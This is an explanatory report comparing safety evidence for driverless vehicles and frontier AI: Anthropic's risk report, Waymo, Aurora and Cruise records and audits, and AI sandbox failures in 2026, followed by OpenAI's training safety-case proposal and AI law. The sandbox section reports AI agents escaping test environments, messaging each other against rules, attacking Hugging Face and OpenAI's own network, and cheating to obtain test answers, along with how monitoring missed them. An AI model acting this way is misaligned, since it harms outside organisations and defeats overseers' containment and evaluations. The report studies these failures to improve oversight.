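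The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out the new argument about misalignment in detail. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts. One comes from misalignment it already knows about, and another from unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations. The last comes from unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. Each part is a product:

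risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Mowshowitz points out that this is true by definition and says he does not know how anyone would measure the quantities. The conclusion depends on arguments that each part is small, and many of these assume that the models have little ability to act covertly. Anthropic accepts that much of its case would fail if this assumption were wrong. It reasoned that its claims supported a "very low" rating, but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

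Mowshowitz accepts many of the claims about current models but finds some of the support for them weak. For example, Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that safeguards would limit the harm from widespread, undetected misalignment. He thinks that if testing and monitoring had missed the problem, the safeguards would probably not prevent the harm either. He also doubts that ruling out the eight specific forms of sabotage Anthropic lists would rule out everything else.

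Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the rating for automated research also rose to "low", and that Anthropic had less confidence in this rating because the company's tests were reaching their limits. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR had warned in its review of the February report that such acceleration could create risk before research was fully automated.

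Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, may request an external review of a Risk Report. According to Mowshowitz, it had not requested one for this report, and he thinks it should at least do so next time. The report includes a review by Claude that raises some of the same concerns as he does, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is not independent.

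The August report also revealed a failure in an area that METR had not reviewed. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. In February, Anthropic had listed the filters among its main protections when it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. A reviewer could have found the gap only by checking where the filters were running.

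## Driverless vehicles: mileage evidence and audited safety cases

METR could question Anthropic's staff about the risk of a catastrophe, but it had no past catastrophes from which to estimate that risk. Driverless vehicles have had enough crashes to count, and US companies have to report them. Companies in this field also write safety cases, publish operating data and bring in outside auditors, so it is possible to compare what each kind of evidence contributes. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a large driverless taxi service in the United States. Aurora launched driverless trucks in Texas in 2025. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, lost its permits in 2023 after giving regulators an incomplete account of a crash.

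### How many miles would be enough

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability p of failing on every mile, whatever happened on the other miles. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians draw the line where such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

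Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50 failed attempts, the bound is 3/50, or the 6 per cent mentioned earlier.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013 US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show by test-driving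 alone, before release, that their cars rarely kill. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test would need only about 4 million miles without an injury.

Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by then. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page the company updates regularly, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. But people have died in crashes involving these cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. In September 2025, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo's comparisons ignore fault, so a count made on the same basis has to include both deaths.

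The formula for zero failures doesn't apply once deaths have occurred, but the same reasoning works for any number of deaths. The upper limit is the death rate at which the chance of seeing the observed number of deaths or fewer would be 5 per cent.

| Deaths counted | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 275 million |
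| 1 | 1.75 per 100 million miles | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 per 100 million miles | 578 million |

Crashes involving Waymo's cars have caused two deaths in 271.3 million miles, or 0.74 per 100 million miles. That is below the human rate, but the record is also compatible with a true rate twice the human one, so it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are more or less deadly than human drivers. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national figure counts each death once and divides by the miles of all vehicles, while a single company's count includes every death in a crash that involves one of its cars. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to compare deaths alone.

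### Waymo's record on injuries

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. It reports a 95 per cent reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

The human figures need adjusting before they can be compared with Waymo's. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that estimate, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The figure for serious injuries is less certain, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks it "unknown" if it can't get one in time. If five such crashes (a number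 chosen for illustration) turned out to be serious, the total would rise from three to eight and the reduction would drop to 86 per cent.

Outsiders can check much of this. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and anyone can download Waymo's data and repeat the calculation. Waymo's researchers have also published earlier comparisons in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises one of them, which found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles.

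The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, did its own analysis. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three had to agree. Driverless Waymos, which had driven about 50 million miles, were involved in 64 of the crashes that met this standard, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 reported by Smart Cities Dive.

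This is the best outside evidence about Waymo's actual risk, though the institute had to take the mileage from Waymo. No federal rule requires companies to report how far their vehicles drive, and the researchers could use only Waymo's figures, so they could not calculate a crash rate for any competitor. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage but cannot show how often the vehicles crash. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the present data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. The institute's method would also be too slow for this, since researchers have to read every report.

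### Software updates and new cities

All these calculations assume that one unchanging driver drove all the miles. Waymo keeps changing its software and combines the miles from every version. It argues that separating them by version would weaken the statistics, and that researchers who study automatic braking even combine data from different manufacturers. This is a fair way to estimate the overall effect of a technology. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the latest version needs evidence about that version, and the combined results could look good even if the latest update made the driving less safe.

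*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles. The cars therefore drove about 100 million miles in the next six months, or 17 million a month. If a new version drove for a month without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would still be about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate. But over the same distance, human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars would have 11 at their average rate. A month is therefore long enough to produce useful injury figures, which Waymo could publish for each major release.

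Waymo's combined injury reduction depends partly on where its cars drove. Its injury rate is much the same in Phoenix (0.56) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human rates it uses for comparison are 1.95 and 6.71, so the reduction is 71 per cent in Phoenix and 90 per cent in San Francisco. IIHS researchers found the opposite order, with 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable may explain the San Francisco result. In Austin, IIHS found 4 per cent more crashes than for human drivers, though from a small sample.

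Neither comparison covers freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Good results in Phoenix are some evidence of safety in the next city, but the company still needs an argument for why they should apply there.

### What the auditor of Waymo's safety case examined

Before releasing a new configuration, Waymo claims in its safety case that the cars are safe enough. It does not base that claim on its crash record, but uses the record afterwards to check whether the claim was justified. This division is sensible, but it means the public can check the crash record much more easily than the argument in the safety case.

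Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) introduced a method for building a safety case whose top-level claim is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Engineers look for hazards in the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the way the company operates it, and set criteria for accepting each risk. The method also includes a Case Credibility Assessment. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) explains that this assessment addresses whether the claims, arguments and evidence are reasonable and trustworthy. Waymo published the method without the completed case, so outsiders do not know which doubts its engineers left unresolved or how narrowly a release passed.

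TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Waymo's safety case programme, according to Waymo (2025). Its auditors read the policies for writing and managing the safety case and interviewed staff to see whether they followed them. They confirmed that the programme met an industry consortium's guidance and the international standard ISO 15026-2, which specifies which parts an assurance case must have and how they fit together, but sets no requirement for the quality of their contents. TÜV SÜD also audited how Waymo's remote staff assist the cars, and visited the site for several days. It had earlier reviewed the company's work with the emergency services, according to Waymo (2024).

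Waymo's chief safety officer described the audit as verifying, among other things, "how we prove the Waymo Driver is safe". Here, "verifying" means checking a process against written guidance, and "prove" means arguing from evidence. The announcement contains no measurement of crash risk and no finding that the evidence in any particular safety case was sufficient. Such an audit can show that Waymo has a proper procedure for finding weak arguments, but not that the procedure found them all. The Nimrod Review criticised military auditors for checking only the procedure.

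### UL 4600 and its assessor

UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles that the standards organisation UL first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case for the whole system, including maintenance, remote operation and foreseeable misuse. It sets no pass mark and no minimum mileage. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the developer has to address the relevant ones and explain why the others do not apply.

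The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show that a claim in the safety case has stopped being true. For example, if the case relies on the car detecting cyclists at 50 metres, repeatedly detecting them only at 30 metres would count against it, even if no cyclist had been hurt. These indicators partly address the problem of software updates, because engineers can see such a change long before it appears in injury statistics.

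An independent assessor then checks whether the case covers the required subjects and whether its reasoning and evidence are sound. The assessor may work for the same company but must be independent of the people who developed the vehicle. A company can therefore claim conformity with UL 4600 without an outside assessment. The standard is voluntary, and Waymo does not list it among the criteria for TÜV SÜD's audit.

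### Koopman's criticisms and Waymo's answers

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting of UL 4600. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports his warning that pages of aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. He and the law professor William Widen have also argued that a good average safety record does not excuse negligent driving or shifting the danger onto a vulnerable group.

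In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which US drivers must not do in case children are crossing. These incidents had added nothing to the injury figures, which would have revealed the fault only after a car had hit a child.

Other critics quoted by Infobae say that the average human driver is too weak a benchmark, because the average includes distracted people and old cars. Waymo's figures might then mainly reflect the benefit of modern automatic brakes. Waymo answers that the average is the right comparison for measuring its effect on current traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Before a release, it also compares its software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver.

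Waymo has a better answer to the objection that its cars are being compared with older ones. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those for cars built between 2018 and 2021. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injuries. Newer brakes evidently explain only a small part of the difference.

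Koopman's objection is harder to answer with statistics. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video". Such data is a good basis for judging how often the cars crash. But every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so one video may show what thousands of cars would do in the same place. A regulator would want to investigate the incident whatever the fleet's average crash rate.

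### Aurora's "closed" safety case

Aurora began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, "following the closure of its safety case". Its trucks had driven just over 1,200 miles without a driver. Even if nothing went wrong in those miles, the 3/n rule excludes only failure rates above one in 400 miles. Almost all the evidence supporting the launch therefore had to come from the safety case, including tests, simulation and driving with a person on board.

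Aurora itself decided that the evidence was complete when it closed the case. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the company concluded its trucks were "acceptably safe" to operate on public roads. Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* says Aurora shared the case with two federal agencies and several in Texas, and published a report on matters such as cybersecurity, remote assistance and operating limits. Texas did not then require a permit, so the agencies did not have to approve or reject the case.

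ITS International reports that "Verifiable AI" played a critical role in closing Aurora's safety case. Aurora uses this name for combining machine learning with fixed rules that its engineers can check, such as stopping at a red light. The name does not mean that anyone outside the company has checked the rules.

Within weeks Aurora put a human observer in the driver's seat. OECD's *Aurora Advances Autonomous Trucking Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) classifies this as a hardware precaution, not an incident. Paccar, which built the trucks, had asked for the observer because some parts were prototypes, though no public agency had required one. Aurora agreed, but maintained that its safety case showed the observer was unnecessary.

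| | What the company published | What outsiders could check | What an outside body examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's crash record | Mileage, crash lists and comparisons | The crash counts and calculations, but not the mileage | The vehicles' actual crash rate (IIHS) |
| Waymo's safety case | The method | The method | The process for writing and managing the case (TÜV SÜD) |
| Aurora's safety case | A framework and a summary report | The framework and the summary | Public agencies received the case but did not have to approve it |

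### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The next day Cruise described the collision to journalists and regulators without mentioning the dragging. A law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate found that staff had tried to inform officials by playing the full video. Connection problems interrupted it, and nobody explained what happened after the taxi first stopped. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had not seen that part of the video and had learned of it from another agency, which Cruise disputed. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

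Cruise had also omitted the dragging from its first written reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

Omitting the dragging would not have changed a crash count, but the dragging revealed a fault in the software, which had misjudged the collision and moved the car with a person underneath. Cruise then had to recall the software in 950 cars. The DMV says it learned of the dragging only from another source.

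*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined mileage and crash reports that companies had filed with regulators. In San Francisco, Cruise's driverless cars had crashed significantly more often than the human benchmark, and Waymo's had crashed less often. Officials could have made this comparison only because California, unlike the federal government, collected mileage data.

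### What vehicle rules require in late 2026

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company can commit a crime by withholding safety information from the authorities, as Cruise did, or by giving them false information. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A vehicle needs government authorisation to be classed as self-driving, and the government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher bar than the average driver in Waymo's comparisons. The government planned to issue permits for small passenger services from 2026 and to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

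The United Nations' vehicle rules, which Britain, the EU and Japan apply, already cover automated lane-keeping. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving more generally and sent it forward for a vote in June. Under the draft, the manufacturer must have a safety management system and write a safety case. An authority or its technical service audits the management system, assesses the safety case, tests the vehicle, and receives reports once it is in use. New UN regulations usually enter into force about six months after adoption.

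Under US federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. No federal standard tests how well a driverless car drives, and NHTSA does not approve one before it goes on the road. The agency can demand crash reports, investigate defects and require recalls. In June 2025 it raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues note that this brought the reports closer to those police receive about human drivers.

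California requires permits from the DMV for testing and general use, and from the state's Public Utilities Commission for carrying passengers. Companies advance in stages, and Waymo (2024) lists four approvals from the commission between July 2019 and August 2023. Since July 2026, police have been able to send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. Rules that the DMV drafted in 2025 would add a safety case to the permit application, so the officials who can refuse the permit would see the company's safety argument.

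## Test environments wrongly assumed to be isolated in 2026

Driverless-car companies test on public roads, where other people can see a crash. AI developers test many of their models in a sandbox, a computing environment that is meant to have no way of affecting the outside world. To find out how well a model can hack, a developer may switch off some of its safeguards and rely on the sandbox to protect real targets. The safety argument for such a test is short:

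1. The model may try to break into computers.
2. It cannot reach any computer outside the sandbox.
3. The test therefore cannot harm outsiders.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the second statement, which turned out to be false at four companies in 2026. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries reporting by The New York Times, notes that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge.

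### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, partly to decide what safeguards the models would need on release. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. Some escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the attack involved more than 17,000 actions over a weekend.

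OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of its technical report on the breach. It wrote this in August, so the statement is evidence of what the company had believed, not a public promise made before the tests. The sandbox had to contain a model that could find unknown flaws, including flaws in a support service the sandbox relied on. OpenAI does not explain in the summary who validated the sandbox or how strong an attacker they tried, but the check evidently did not cover those conditions.

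| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Exchanged forbidden messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw both in late May |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI's security team closed the weaknesses it knew of, and testing resumed |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning in these tests |
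| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own network | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate |

The first recorded internet access was on 26 May, 54 days before the alert. In late May the internal team saw a confirmed defeater for the claim of isolation, so every test that relied on the claim lost its support until somebody repaired the sandbox or changed the argument. But the people who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were. They treated the problem as a security fault in one service, fixed it and let the tests continue.

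OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day. The software developer Willison (2026) used a conference talk by OpenAI to reconstruct how the company found out, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. After its internal investigation, the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

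OpenAI also relied on the sandbox more than it needed to. It had left out the instructions and controls that surround its models in commercial products, and later found that some of these could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. It already had software that searches a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. According to DT Next, two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could be released on time. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company took all security concerns seriously.

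The claim that the scores measured the models' own ability also depended on isolation. Most of the agents already had the correct answers through cheating, so their scores partly reflected how good they were at finding answers elsewhere. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the scoring software also checked how they found each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them no points.

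At OpenAI's request, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and published a 91-page analysis in August. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period includes the attack, but not the warning signs of May and June or the alert on 19 July. To learn why nobody at OpenAI acted sooner, the public depends mainly on the company's own account.

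### Mistakes by outside testers

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, report that a contractor had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The models took data from one of the organisations and left malicious software at another. Anthropic discovered the error only about three months after the first of these tests.

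OpenAI's sandbox failed against an unusually capable attacker, whereas Anthropic's test environment was connected to the outside when it should not have been. Someone could have discovered that connection before the test by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

Freedman and Hadfield, who want licensed outside bodies to check AI companies, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This argument fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and announced it five days before OpenAI did. Without OpenAI's disclosure, however, the public might not have learned whose agents were responsible.

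The incidents at Google and Meta happened in tests run by the contractor Irregular. An outside tester that is free to report bad results may still be wrong about which systems the model can reach. Suppose a developer and its contractor each miss a live connection one time in ten. If they check independently, both will miss it about one time in 100. If either relies on the other's check instead, the chance is still one in ten.

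### What a test of a sandbox can show

Since July OpenAI has been testing its sandboxes by having its strongest models try to escape. This is a much better check than trusting the design, but a test with no escapes doesn't show that the escape rate is zero. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the 3/n rule from the driverless-car calculations puts the upper bound on that rate at 0.3 per cent per attempt. Running each of the 898 tasks ten times would give 8,980 runs, so the test result would still be consistent with an expected 27 escapes. One escape may be enough to cause an incident if the agent can tell the others how it got out. A stronger model may also succeed where the models used in the test failed, so the developer has to repeat the test as its models improve.

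OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, when OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the replay is weak evidence of how they would handle something new.

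A fairer test came in September, when a model in training reached the live internet because of a configuration error. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That was a large improvement on 54 days, but isolation had failed again, two months after OpenAI began strengthening it.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases in training

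Security experts quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought OpenAI's technical report left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. OpenAI partly answered this on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation", ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

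Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three technical parts:

- **Training:** People and AI agents review the training tasks and repair those that reward cheating. The developer also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment:** Red teams repeatedly attack the sandbox and the systems around it. The developer stores records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
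- **Monitoring:** The developer shows that its monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

The containment tests would include every service the model could access during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That addresses the gap in the July validation. OpenAI would also prepare a plan to pause every affected run as soon as a new problem might invalidate the safety case. Such a plan could have stopped the tests in May, but only if the team that saw the agents online had reported it and somebody had known which runs depended on the sandbox, for instance from a register of assumptions.

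The guidelines' narrow scope is a weakness. The Indian Express notes that they cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation, although agents had first escaped in training. Some of the measures, such as the unalterable records, also apply to evaluations and internal use, but the safety case OpenAI requires is for the training run.

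Before a run could start or continue, a staff member other than the author would write a "dissent report" on any flaws in the argument, with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Internal oversight bodies could read the case, and auditors would get enough access to check whether it was valid.

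The dissent report closely resembles Leveson's remedy for confirmation bias, since its writer has to look for reasons why the run is unsafe. A single veto can also stop a run, but the leaders who hold that power all work for OpenAI, and in Bu's account, auditors have no power to stop one. The two employees who complained about monitoring had already raised the kind of objection a dissent report should contain. The new procedure would have entitled them to a response, though they might have received the same one about the release date.

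The procedure also depends on staff feeling free to object. Within about a week of the proposal, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Even if OpenAI's account is right, employees who don't believe it may write milder dissent reports.

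The first outside responses were mainly news reports. The Indian Express described a shift from identifying risks to dealing with them, while Bu expected longer and more expensive training. David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and published an essay on 3 October that did not respond directly to the proposal. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wanted AI companies to have redundant safety systems like those at nuclear plants and busy airports. He was asking for that rigour now, whereas OpenAI had presented it as a goal.

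By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it accepted that it should not rely on sandboxing alone and said that responsible training of frontier models meant giving them no live internet access. It also said that its decisions on whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves open whether anyone outside the responsible team must review a particular decision.

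OpenAI does not appear to have published a safety case for any training run. *Safety Systems*, its online list of safety research and releases, includes the September guidelines and separate posts on monitoring and on securing the training environment, but its recent entries include no completed safety case. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company now supports its claims of isolation with tests or still assumes they are true. Four outside organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November may learn more. OpenAI describes their work as "complementing our safety cases", according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

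On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed that all developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting common benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity may help show how capable a model is, but a developer would need separate evidence that its monitors work and run on every test.

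## What the law demands of a developer's safety claims

No law in the European Union or the United States requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to convince an authority that the model is safe before releasing it. Existing rules require less. Some require the developer to publish a claim about safety, some to declare that a system meets set requirements, and some to allow checks by an outside body. Others punish false statements. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

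| Rule | What the developer must do | Outside check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | None required | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | None required | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same | Annual audit of compliance | Starts 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assess the system and declare that it conforms | Required for some systems | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
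| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce severe risks | Part of a voluntary code, with exceptions | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing new | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | In stages from 2027 to 2029 |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls and a board committee | An external auditor | Voluntary, signed September 2026 |

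### Publishing a claim: California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

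SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, including the results and how far outside assessors took part. A system card containing this information is enough. The law sets no limit on acceptable risk, and the developer sets its own thresholds. The developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but need not use any for a particular model. A document can therefore satisfy SB 53 without containing a safety case, because the developer has to report its findings but doesn't have to argue that they are good enough.

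A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The law does not give the office power to approve or reject the models.

A regulator may not hear about serious warning signs. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but most of the listed categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that caused harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face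 disproved a claim about isolation that many tests relied on. But it killed and injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted this last category.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar in scope and substance, according to the law firm DLA Piper's comparison of the three state laws, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, whereas California's limit stays at $1 million, which is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold.

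### Declaring conformity: high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act (2024) treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including sorting job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act calls the check against these requirements a conformity assessment.

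For most of the listed uses, the developer assesses its own system, and no outsider has to review the evidence. The developer checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark on a recruitment tool would mean that the developer had done its own verification and accepted legal responsibility for the result.

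Some systems need assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, is one example, though a developer that fully applies the official European standards may assess its own system instead. AI that is a safety component in an already regulated product follows that product's assessment procedure. An AI door controller in the office lift from the earlier example would be assessed under the EU's lift rules, which involve a notified body.

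The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data, demand further tests, or run its own tests if it finds the developer's inadequate. It can also refuse a certificate, which the developer must have to sell the system. This procedure comes closer than the other general AI rules discussed here to requiring regulatory-grade evidence, but it covers a system for a particular purpose, not the general-purpose model inside it.

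The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties for the listed uses would otherwise have started in August 2026.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Providers that don't sign it, such as Meta, must show compliance by other means.

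Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a model report. It must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including how large the safety margins are, and give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming had asked for such conditions. The report is much closer to a safety case than anything California requires.

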